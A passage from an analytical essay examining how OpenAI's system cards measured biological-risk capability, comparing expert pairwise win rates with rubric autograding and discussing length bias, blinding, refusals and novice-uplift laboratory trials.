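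Only ten papers tested this effect, so its size is uncertain, and a teenager's exam is very different from a laboratory protocol. But the same thing could easily happen in a comparison with expert answers. Suppose the expert's gel instructions give no running time and the model's give one that is far too long. The model's answer looks more complete, but a student would do better with the expert's, because a student who notices that the time is missing can look it up, while one who is given a wrong time has no reason to check it.

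People seem to favor longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, human annotators chose the longer of two chatbot answers 60.2% of the time, and language-model judges did so 64.9% of the time. Neither figure measures length bias directly, because longer answers may also be better. The gap between humans and models is more informative, since both judged the same pairs. On overall quality, the models' extra preference for length was close to zero when the two answers were of similar length and about 9 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that content varies with length, so even this gap doesn't isolate the effect of wordiness.

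### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Developers could raise their win rates by making their chatbots write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for this advantage, summarized in *RainbowPO* (2024). The correction fits a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the question, the chatbot and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets that difference to zero and calculates how often the chatbot would have won.

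In a simplified form, the regression is

log-odds of a model win = q + b × (extra words in the model's answer / 100)

Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons, its answers are 200 words longer than the experts', and the estimated effect of length, b, is 0.2 log-odds per 100 extra words. A 70% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Length accounts for 0.40 of that, which leaves 0.45, or a length-controlled win rate of 61%.

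The length correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's chatbot ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on pairs of answers, so the correction brought the automated judge closer to human voters, who may have some length bias of their own.

OpenAI has not published the lengths of the answers, so nobody outside the company can calculate a length-controlled win rate for o1-preview. A rough stress test is to assume that every o1-preview answer was longer than the expert's, and that evaluators preferred longer answers as strongly as the people in *PRIMEAPE*, who chose them 60.2% of the time. Removing all of that preference would lower the accuracy win rate from 72.4% to about 63%. o1-preview would still be ahead, and the correction is probably too large, because some of the 60.2% must reflect better content.

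Even if the answer lengths were available, the regression could be unreliable on OpenAI's data. It needs some pairs of about equal length, because if the model's answer is always much longer, the result for equal lengths is an extrapolation. With only a few expert answers per question, the shortest might also happen to be the worst, and the regression would then attribute its loss to brevity. The tester would also need a separate b for each criterion, since a longer procedure may seem more accurate but harder to carry out.

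### Whether evaluators could tell which answer was the model's

Blinding means keeping evaluators from knowing who wrote each answer. Patwardhan and colleagues blinded evaluators in *GDPval*, and OpenAI did so in its January 2024 study, but OpenAI does not say whether it blinded them for the expert comparisons.

Knowing which answer the model wrote could bias graders for or against it, and so raise or lower its win rate. A biologist who distrusts AI might check the model's answer more closely and find more errors in it. Another might assume that the model was trained on all the relevant literature and give it the benefit of the doubt on an unfamiliar step.

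Removing the labels may not be enough, because many people can recognize AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether English articles were written by humans or AI. Four people who rarely used AI for writing did about as well as chance, though they were confident in their answers. Five people who used it often caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

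The articles included some by o1-pro, a version of the o1 model described in OpenAI's December card. The majority of the five frequent users identified 29 of the 30 in the first batch, but one of the five caught only 17%. The most common clues were words that AI models use often, such as "crucial", followed by formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

A laboratory procedure has less room than a magazine article for words typical of AI writing, so it may be harder to identify as AI-written. Comparison with an expert answer would make this easier, because an evaluator who knows how the test works knows that exactly one answer in each pair is the model's and only has to decide which seems more like AI. The expert answers also recur, so an evaluator may recognize one from an earlier pair.

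Seeing the same expert answers repeatedly could also bias the judges. At Bing, Thomas and colleagues found that judges scored a web page about half a point higher, on a 100-point scale, for each time they had already seen the same website. If biologists respond to repetition in the same way, they would favor the expert answers slightly more each time they saw them, and the model's win rate would be slightly too low.

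### Asking evaluators to guess the author

A tester can check the blinding by asking evaluators, after each verdict, which answer they think the model wrote. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. In 200 comparisons, chance alone would usually produce between 86 and 114 correct guesses, so 150 would be clear evidence that evaluators could tell which answer was the model's.

It is harder to find out whether this affected their verdicts. One check is to compare the model's win rate when evaluators correctly guessed which answer was the AI's with its win rate when they guessed wrong, but the two rates can differ greatly even if nobody was biased. Suppose every evaluator judges fairly and then guesses that the better answer is the AI's. The guess is correct whenever the model wins and wrong whenever it loses, so the two win rates are 100% and 0%.

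Two designs could test whether evaluators judge answers differently when they think a model wrote them, without asking the evaluators to guess the source. In the first, a separate group of biologists would guess which answers came from the model, without judging quality. The tester would then check whether the model's most recognizable answers win unusually often or rarely with the evaluators. But recognizable answers may also differ in quality. The second design avoids this problem by attaching the labels "human" and "AI" at random and explaining this to the evaluators afterwards. Any difference in win rate between the two labels would then come from the label.

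### What reformatting can remove

OpenAI says it formatted the expert answers "to control for stylistic differences". It does not say whether a person or a model did this, how much the text changed, or whether the model answers went through the same process.

Light reformatting can give both answers the same headings, numbered steps, units and spelling. This is worth doing because it removes the most obvious signs of authorship and probably makes the expert's notes easier to read. But other features may sway experts more. In the study of examiners, correcting spelling, punctuation and grammar changed the rankings by the equivalent of about 1 mark, and tidying up crossed-out text changed them by less than 1. Neither effect was statistically significant. Better handwriting seemed to help more, by nearly 5 marks, but that doesn't matter for typed answers. The blanks had the largest effect, and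 reformatting can't supply missing details such as a running time.

A heavier edit could rewrite both answers in the same voice. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased, and the majority of their frequent users still sorted all 60 articles in that batch correctly. Rewriting the expert's answer as well might work better, because both texts would then have the same style. But whoever rewrites an answer may also improve it. A language model asked to tidy up "run gel, check against ladder" could add a voltage and a time that the expert never gave, and the evaluator would then be comparing one model's work with another's. The rewrite could also drop a warning and make the expert look careless.

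A tester could guard against both by having a second expert check that each reformatted answer keeps the original steps and quantities. OpenAI could also have rescored the reformatted answers with the original rubric, since a change in scores would mean the editing had altered more than the style.

### When a correction removes real quality

A good objection to much of this is that an answer that gives exact volumes, explains why each step matters and reads clearly is more useful to the person following it. If the model's gel answer is longer because it includes the stain that makes the DNA visible, a length correction treats part of that advantage as bias. The regression cannot distinguish a necessary step from padding. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbot answers, similarly calls style difficult to disentangle from genuine preference.

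The objection does not apply to correcting for position, because a procedure works equally well whichever side of the screen it appears on. It is strongest for the understanding criterion, because evaluators had to say which answer was easier to understand, and correcting for clear writing would remove what they were judging. It partly applies to accuracy, where added detail should count if it is correct but a clear style should not.

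For accuracy, an experiment would be more convincing than a regression. A tester could take an answer about running a gel and make a second version with several added sentences that only repeat what it already says. If evaluators prefer the padded version to the expert's answer more often than they prefer the original, they are rewarding length. If the padding makes no difference, the longer answers in the real test probably won because of their content.

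## Pairwise choice compared with rubric scoring

A rubric grader reads one answer at a time and checks it against a written list, so the score does not depend on the quality of a competing answer. Padding does not raise the score on a good rubric, because the grader gives points only for required content. OpenAI also used rubric grading for answers to its long-form biorisk questions.

In the September 2024 card, the two methods seem to give very different results for GPT-4o. Evaluators found its answers about as accurate as the experts', but its rubric score may have been close to zero.

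### How the Gryphon rubric works

Gryphon Scientific's rubrics for the January 2024 study measured each answer against a gold-standard performance of the task and distinguished levels of quality in detail. OpenAI reported scores for accuracy (the key steps), completeness (the supporting detail), and innovation (new approaches, including ones missing from the other two rubrics).

None of these scores rewards clear writing, which has its own criterion in the expert comparison.

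The accuracy rule that a missed early step forfeits the later ones applies only within a section of the rubric, so an answer can still earn points elsewhere. In a simplified version, the steps in a section follow a strict order and carry equal points:

section score = (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …) / number of steps

Each x is 1 if the answer gets that step right and 0 if it doesn't, so a single 0 makes every later term 0. The table shows the effect on a section with five steps, assuming the model is equally likely to get each step right.

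| Chance of getting each step right | Average score, ordinary points | Average score, no credit after a miss | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 54% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 59% |

Under this rule, a model that gets half the steps right scores only 19%, and one that gets 80% of them right scores nearly three times as much. A low score can therefore come from a model that gets many steps right, and a modest improvement can look like a large one.

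### From human graders to an autograder

In January 2024, the main grader was a specialist with a PhD in virology and more than ten years' experience assessing research that could be misused. An autograder (a language model that applies the rubric) only checked the human scores.

By September, OpenAI was using an autograder, the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview, as its main grader. The company checked the autograder's agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted both the rubric and the autograder based on the expert's feedback.

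OpenAI does not report how often the autograder and the expert agreed, how many answers the expert checked, or whether the expert checked new answers after the adjustments to the autograder. Agreement is usually higher on the answers used to tune a grader than on new ones. With only one expert, it is also hard to tell whether the autograder applies a standard that most specialists would accept or one person's opinions.

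The autograder, pre-mitigation o1-preview, also graded its own answers, because it was one of the models on the chart. A detailed rubric limits how much a grader can favor its own answers, but some bias could still have widened the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o.

OpenAI has disclosed more about a different autograder, a model that checks facts in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this autograder agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. When OpenAI staff examined the disagreements, they found that the autograder tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. It could search the web and was not judging laboratory procedures, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the human is right whenever a human and an autograder disagree.

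### Two answers that fail and two that pass

A rubric for the question about checking a DNA fragment on a gel might have five steps, worth 2 points each:

1. Make a gel of a suitable strength.
2. Add a stain that makes the DNA visible.
3. Load the sample beside a ladder.
4. Run the current for a suitable time.
5. Compare the sample's position with the ladder.

An answer that misses a step gets no points for later ones. The pass mark is 8, the accuracy score OpenAI used in January 2024 as its threshold for increased concern.

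Suppose the model's and the expert's answers both omit the stain. The model's answer is otherwise correct, but the expert's also omits the running time. Each answer earns only 2 points, for the gel, because a student following either one would see no DNA. But every evaluator prefers the model's answer on accuracy because it has one fewer fault.

Now suppose both answers are complete and correct, and differ only in which of two common salt solutions carries the current. Each earns 10 points, and evaluators split evenly because they have no good reason to prefer either.

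| | Model's rubric score | Expert's rubric score | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forget the stain | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Both are complete | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The model has a higher win rate when its answers are useless than when they are perfect. A tester who saw only the win rates would think the model was more capable when its answers were useless.

With ordinary point scoring, the first model would have scored 8 out of 10, a pass, and the expert 6. The harsh score comes from the rule about missed steps, and it is fair only if the missing step is essential. Staining may not be, because a student who sees a blank gel may work out what went wrong and add the stain afterwards.

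Rubric scoring can also reveal danger that a pairwise comparison misses. If a model's answer passes the rubric but the expert's is slightly better, evaluators who always spot the difference would give the model a win rate of 0%, even though someone who had only the model's answer could follow it successfully.

### What each method measures

| | Expert comparison | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often specialists prefer the model's answer to an expert's | How much of the required content an answer contains |
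| Lowest result | The expert always wins, but the model's answer may still work | No points, for a near miss or a refusal alike |
| Highest result | The model always wins, but its answer may still fail | Every required point, with no credit for doing better than the list |
| Main cost | Biologists' time for every new model | Writing the rubric and checking the grader |
| Main errors | Missed omissions, and preferences for position, length or style | Gaps in the rubric, uneven grading, and valid alternatives marked wrong |

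Pairwise choice takes much more human time than rubric scoring by an autograder. If each of the 5,575 comparisons in the September card took ten minutes, the evaluators would have spent about 930 hours. The rubric chart in the same card covers three models and five stages, with scores averaged over 200 trials. If that means 200 answers per model at each stage, the autograder marked 3,000 answers, and OpenAI could have had it mark thousands more without hiring anyone.

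Repetition doesn't make up for having few questions. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its usual confidence intervals can be too narrow on very small datasets, because it calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which misses some of the variation between problems.

Differences in grader strictness affect pairwise comparisons less than rubric scores. A strict grader is strict on both answers in a pair, so the effect mostly cancels out. Under a rubric, the same grader lowers the score of every answer, and readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model or the grader is responsible.

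Rubrics have a similar advantage against answers that look more complete than they are. In the study of school examiners described earlier, replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a paper's rank but not its official marks. If biologists react the same way, a model that fills every gap with a confident guess would gain in an expert comparison but not on a rubric.

Rubric scoring is vulnerable when models can search the web, because a model that finds the rubric online can copy the required points. In its February 2025 system card for deep research, a tool that browses the web to write long reports, OpenAI listed leaked rubrics among the ways a test can become contaminated. Keeping the rubric private prevents this, but outsiders then cannot check whether its criteria are the right ones.

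### Why GPT-4o's two results seem to conflict

Pre-mitigation GPT-4o had a 51.5% win rate on accuracy. Its rubric score is less certain because OpenAI's chart doesn't label the bars with figures. Righetti read it as possibly as low as about 0%. In the text, OpenAI reports only that the two o1 models performed well on acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, "often achieving significant uplifts over GPT-4o". "Often" suggests that GPT-4o was not far behind in some cases, so its score may not have been near zero at some stages.

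Evaluators preferred GPT-4o's answer to the expert answer in 51.5% of comparisons. If GPT-4o's answers all failed and the expert answers all passed, evaluators who could tell the difference would have given GPT-4o a win rate of 0%. A 51.5% win rate would then mean a serious failure of expert judgment, so other explanations are worth considering first.

**The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o.** OpenAI identifies GPT-4o as a pre-mitigation model in its text on the expert comparisons, but not in its text on the rubric scores. If the launched version took the rubric test, refusals alone could explain a score near zero. GPT-4.5 shows how large the effect can be:

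| GPT-4.5's rubric score | Ideation | Acquisition | Magnification | Formulation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mitigation | 25% | 28% | 59% | 0% | 19% |
| Post-mitigation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI attributes the zeros in the bottom row to refusals. If refusals also explain GPT-4o's rubric result, the two results don't conflict, because a version that refused failed the rubric test and a version that cooperated matched the experts. But OpenAI labels the model simply "GPT-4o" on both charts, so both may show the same version. OpenAI also had a suitable version available, the research-only GPT-4o it had used in August.

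OpenAI adjusted the rubric while checking the autograder, and the scale seems to have changed too. In January 2024, the lowest possible accuracy score was 1 out of 10, so an average of 0% would have been impossible without rescaling. For the GPT-4o evaluation in August, OpenAI reported pass rates, and in September it reported "accuracy".

A stricter rubric could help explain why novices using GPT-4o did much better in August than GPT-4o did alone in September. But it would explain the 51.5% win rate only if the expert answers also failed under it, since a rate near 50% is unsurprising when both sets of answers are poor. Righetti reads the August results as showing that 30–50% of the experts' answers passed, so the three best answers to each question probably passed under the old rubric. OpenAI has not published their scores under the new one.

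The autograder may have been too strict, and the rule about missed steps magnifies a grader's mistakes. In the simplified five-step section, a grader that wrongly rejects one correct step in five would give perfect answers an average score of 54%. If the model also knew only half the steps, its average would fall to about 13%.

That is low but not zero. The pre-mitigation version of GPT-4.5, which is newer and larger than GPT-4o, scored 0% on formulation but 59% on magnification. This suggests that a strict rubric would also give GPT-4o uneven scores. Strict grading could therefore explain a very low score at some stages, but it is a weaker explanation if GPT-4o scored near zero at every stage.

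**The evaluators may have missed fatal omissions.** A grader with a rubric is told to look for the stain, while an evaluator has to notice that it is missing. PhD scientists had a median score of 42% at fixing planted errors, which shows how easily experts can overlook a fault in a written procedure. But missed omissions could explain the whole conflict only if evaluators overlooked or excused GPT-4o's failures in more than half of all comparisons, assuming that the expert answers passed. Evaluators would also have had to overlook or excuse failures less often in the expert answers, which were also compared with the o1 models' answers, than in GPT-4o's. Missed omissions probably contributed to the conflict but are unlikely to be its only cause.

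If GPT-4o scored close to zero at every stage, refusals are the simplest explanation. If its scores were low but uneven, a strict rubric and some missed omissions would be enough to explain them. OpenAI could narrow this down by naming the version of GPT-4o used in the rubric test and by running the expert answers through the autograder. The second step would take little work, since the answers and the grader already exist, and it would show whether the experts that the models beat could pass the rubric.

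### Ratings and direct choices in the persuasion tests

The two methods also contrast in the September card's persuasion testing. For ChangeMyView, a test based on a Reddit forum, OpenAI collected 3,000 separate ratings from 1 to 5 and calculated how often a random model argument would outscore a random human one.

Suppose a Reddit user thinks guests should take off their shoes indoors. Four model arguments against this view get ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5, and four human arguments get 2, 3, 4 and 4. There are 16 ways to pair a model argument with a human one. The model's argument is rated higher in nine pairs, the same in five and lower in two. The model's win rate is 56% if ties don't count as wins and 72% if each tie counts as half a win.

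The ratings also measure how persuasive the arguments are, which a direct choice does not. The model's arguments average 4.0 and the human ones 3.25. If every rating were one point lower, the win rate would be the same, but the averages would show that both sets were less persuasive.

This method has a drawback when different people rate the two arguments, because some people are stricter than others. Suppose the model's arguments are truly one point better, each person's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, and strictness varies between people with the same standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, the model would win 76% of pairs rated by the same person but only 69% of pairs rated by two different people. OpenAI does not say how it assigned arguments to evaluators, so ChangeMyView may understate how far ahead the better models were.

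Parallel Generation, the test of short political messages, used direct choices between two messages. Both messages in a pair supported the same side and came from the same prompt. GPT-4o wrote one of them, so the test had no human baseline.

| Model | Outscores a human argument (ChangeMyView) | Preferred to GPT-4o (Parallel Generation) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, post-mitigation | 81.8% | 53.9% |
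| GPT-4o | 78.1% | baseline |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 75.7% | 48.8% |
| o1-mini, post-mitigation | 69.5% | 46.8% |
| o1-mini, pre-mitigation | 68.4% | 48.3% |

OpenAI called the two rankings strikingly similar and took this as a sign that the tests were robust. Only the two versions of o1-mini switch places. This is moderately good evidence that ratings and direct choices can rank models similarly, although the comparison covers only five entries and the gaps in Parallel Generation are small.

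The percentages are not comparable because the opponents differ. Parallel Generation could not show whether any of the models wrote as persuasively as a person. OpenAI based its conclusion that they were not clearly superhuman on ChangeMyView, where it set the threshold for superhuman performance at the 95th percentile of human arguments.

In biology too, expert comparisons and rubric scores both put the o1 models ahead of GPT-4o on accuracy, but they appear to conflict on how good GPT-4o's answers were in absolute terms. A win rate is better for ranking models than for judging whether their answers would work.

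### What OpenAI kept

Expert comparisons disappeared from OpenAI's biology tests after the o3-mini card in January 2025. The rubric lasted longer.

| Card | Date | Expert comparisons | Rubric scores on long-form questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Deep research | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | Yes |
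| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | No | No |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | October 2026 | No | No |

OpenAI gave no reason for dropping the comparisons in either of the February cards. The GPT-4.5 card also omitted ChangeMyView and Parallel Generation, leaving two persuasion tests in which models manipulate other models. In that card, OpenAI did say it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion, because real-world persuasion depends on more than good writing, including how people personalize messages and how often others see them.

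OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that the rubric test was "reaching a point of saturation", which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them. For the pre-mitigation models, the text reports only that the version without web access scored above 20% in every category. That is compatible with very high scores in most of them, but it does not demonstrate saturation by itself. GPT-4.5's scores ranged from 0% to 59%, so the test could still distinguish weaker models from stronger ones.

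OpenAI may have meant that it had the answer to the test's main question, since it added that pre-mitigation models seemed able to pull together information relevant to biological threats. A test can stop being useful for a safety decision before every model gets a perfect score.

### A fixed grader for better models

In August 2025, OpenAI still used o1-preview as the autograder, although GPT-5 was much more capable. Keeping the same grader makes scores easier to compare over time, and a weaker model can check an answer for listed points even if it could not have written that answer. But a weaker grader may fail to recognize a correct method that the rubric does not mention, and better models are more likely to find such methods.

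By then, the GPT-5 version trained to help with any request seemed able to handle all five stages, including ideation, where o1-preview and o1-mini had done poorly.

The GPT-5 card also describes TroubleshootingBench, a test that compares models with human experts without using pairwise choices. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. Twelve other experts with PhDs then took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as a guide for judging models.

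This design avoids some of the problems of both older methods. People and models answer the same questions, so a tester can see whether a model beats the experts and how many problems each solves. The questions also start from a known mistake, which gives the grader something definite to look for. But short answers about one mistake can't show whether a model could write a whole procedure, which the long-form questions tested.

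### Win rates without human judges

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), on a model for life science research, includes neither long-form rubric scores nor expert comparisons among its biology tests. It does use the term "win rate", but for how often the model beats Ledidi, a free design program, at designing DNA sequences that certain proteins should bind to. Other prediction software scores the results. OpenAI set a win rate of 80% as its threshold for significant design ability, and the model fell well short.

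This comparison has a numerical target, so a design cannot win by being longer or easier to read. The result still depends on the scoring software being right, because nobody made the DNA and measured the binding. The 80% threshold is more demanding than parity, presumably because small wins over a free program would matter little.

The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists four familiar tests of troubleshooting and knowledge and four newer ones on topics such as protein function. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups biology tests by the risk level they help assess, with a further group for information only.

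Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out three of the newer tests:

- Bio-Probe asks a model how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks a model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in biology. It measures how accurate the predictions are and grades the novelty of the method separately.
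- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms.

The first two check the model's predictions against real data, so no expert has to guess whether an answer would work. EUREKA-Bench also separates accuracy from novelty, much as the Gryphon rubric did. But a model can predict results well without being able to explain a procedure to a beginner, so these tests do not directly replace the long-form questions.

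### What other testers report

Most biology tests at the large AI companies produce absolute scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The remaining evaluations could include pairwise comparisons.

The biology section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers a trial of how much the model helps people, probing by experts, long-form virology tasks and several sets of questions. None of these has judges choose between a model's answer and an expert's.

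Outside testers also tend to score people and models separately. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that the model scored higher than every human expert on its knowledge tests. The model's results on longer tasks, which required it to act as well as answer questions, were strong but less conclusive.

After its assessors judged accuracy, the UK's AI Security Institute carried out the laboratory work described earlier. This work can reveal a missing stain even if every expert who read the protocol overlooked it.

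## What a win over an expert answer shows about risk

On accuracy, o1 had a 75% win rate, so biologists usually found its answers more accurate than an expert's. Concluding that o1 would make someone more dangerous takes four claims:

1. Evaluators prefer the model's answers to the experts' answers.
2. The answers they prefer are better.
3. Better answers help a person do more than the internet would.
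4. The extra help is large enough to matter in a laboratory.

OpenAI in effect accepted all of this for people who were already experts. For everyone else, it rejected the last claim.

### The Medium and High thresholds

Under the framework OpenAI used at the time, a model was rated Medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat. One way for a model to be rated High was to give anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create one. A High rating would have delayed the model's release.

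OpenAI rated o1 Medium risk, the same as o1-preview and o1-mini. It concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but the added risk was limited because those experts already knew a lot. It also concluded that o1 did not enable non-experts to create a threat, because creating one "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

OpenAI separately tested whether o1 could help with new kinds of threat. Specialists from Signature Science, an organization that works on national security and the life sciences, tried 34 scenarios with the pre-mitigation model. They rated 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High. The model was good at pulling together published research, but they found no significant help in designing something both new and feasible.

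A model could therefore beat the expert answers on all three criteria and still be rated Medium, because the comparisons are much more relevant to the Medium threshold than to the High one. If biologists prefer the model's answer to another biologist's, an expert could probably learn something from the model. Someone who has taken one undergraduate course may not be able to use the same answer, and nobody with so little training judged the pairs.

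### Whether the preferred answers are better

The preference for o1-preview's answers over the experts' is fairly reliable for the questions OpenAI used, because order and length effects as large as those in other studies would shrink o1-preview's lead on accuracy but not remove it. The win rates are a less reliable guide to other questions, since the test may have had only about five questions.

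The o1 models did worse than experts at finding and fixing faults, which is a stronger reason for doubt. On OpenAI's open-ended test of faulty protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On BioLP-Bench, o1-preview scored 36% and both versions of o1 scored 33–34%, while the average expert scored 38.4%. A model that writes better procedures than experts but is worse at finding errors may be winning partly because its own errors are hard to notice.

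A more innocent explanation is that a model could easily be better at writing a standard procedure, which draws on wide reading, than at fixing one, which requires working out what went wrong from an unexpected result. The o1 models also beat the median expert on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, but not the experts' consensus score.

A beginner needs written instructions to start and advice when something goes wrong, such as a first DNA gel coming out blank. The expert comparisons tested only the written instructions.

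### Whether better answers help people

OpenAI's cards include one exercise in which people worked with the models, called expert probing. For the December card, six biologists answered the long-form questions over a week while holding extended conversations with o1. All six found o1 significantly more useful than the internet alone and said it sped up their searches. Two said it helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online. The experts also found that it sometimes invented facts or gave incorrect details.

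The results of OpenAI's expert probing are weak evidence of uplift. OpenAI says the probing is meant to find out how well experts do with and without the model, but it reports only the experts' opinions, with no scores for their answers and no comparison group. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, especially if it saves effort.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, directly measured how people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments performed on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The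 available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

With models, the novices' accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

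These results are good evidence that models can help beginners with written work. They also show that a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it helps. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49% and experts scored 33%, but novices using models scored 25%. Comparing the model only with experts would have left out the novices' lower score.

On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. A person working with a model can therefore do better than the model alone, but this did not happen reliably.

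The exception most relevant to OpenAI's long-form questions is the Long-Form Virology task set. Novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models made no difference because every participant was given the key paper and didn't have to find it. If so, models help most when people have to find written knowledge, and much less once they have the right document.

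That explanation is plausible but far from certain. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and the models refused some requests. The task also involved computer-based design work, which differs from writing a long answer.

Refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of difficulty with safeguards among 89.6% of the participants who used models. They based this figure mostly on participants' free-text comments, so it may include people who had trouble but did not mention it.

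### Whether the tests could rule out danger

OpenAI's argument about hands-on skill concerned laboratory work, but the company had no laboratory results when it released o1-preview. It was still developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory and relied on three multiple-choice tests in the meantime.

In November 2024, Righetti argued that a test can rule out danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. For example, if a student can't name the parts of a microscope, a teacher can be fairly sure that the student can't repair one. A student who can name every part may or may not be able to repair the microscope.

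Righetti found that none of the three multiple-choice tests clearly met both conditions:

| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice in the lab? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faulty protocols | Yes | No. It scored 81%, and experts using Google scored about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Unclear, since OpenAI shared no example questions | Unclear. It scored about 69%, with no expert score for comparison |
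| DNA cloning problems | Perhaps not, since real work may be simpler | Not clearly. It scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing |

OpenAI partly addressed this criticism in its December card. It made the protocol test harder by asking for written answers, and it added expert scores, which the o1 models fell short of. But a model that scores a few points below experts can still be useful to a beginner.

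Righetti did not apply the rule to the expert comparisons, but it fits them well. They meet the first condition, because answering a question on paper is clearly easier than guiding a beginner through the work. But the o1 models won, so the comparisons do not meet the second condition, and they gave OpenAI no grounds for ruling out danger.

Even a low win rate would not have been enough, since a losing answer can still work.

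Passing a test that is clearly harder than the real task would be strong evidence that a model is dangerous. Answering questions is easier than laboratory work, so a high win rate can't establish danger.

### What happened in the laboratory

A good written answer can raise someone's chance of success by a large factor and still make little practical difference. Suppose 50% of students find a correct gel procedure online and 75% get one from a model. The number who succeed then depends on how many can carry out a correct procedure.

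| Students who can carry out a correct procedure | Success with the internet | Success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 8% | 4% | 6% |

The model makes success 1.5 times as likely in both rows. In the second row, that means only two more students in every hundred succeed, and a trial with 75 students in each group would probably not detect the difference.

Something like this may have happened in Active Site's trial of 153 novices, which Righetti helped lead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 77 participants could use models as well as the internet and 76 had only the internet. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions with no technical guidance from staff. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

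The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that represented the laboratory work of making a virus. Four people who had models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results were more favorable to the models. On growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models.

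The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat it as exploratory.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

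### Whether hands-on skill was the obstacle

The low completion rates seem to support OpenAI's view that a lack of hands-on skill keeps beginners from succeeding, but a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), complicates that explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a DNA assembly task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work.

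The trial's researchers counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task. This rate may exaggerate how often people failed at the bench, because many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group.

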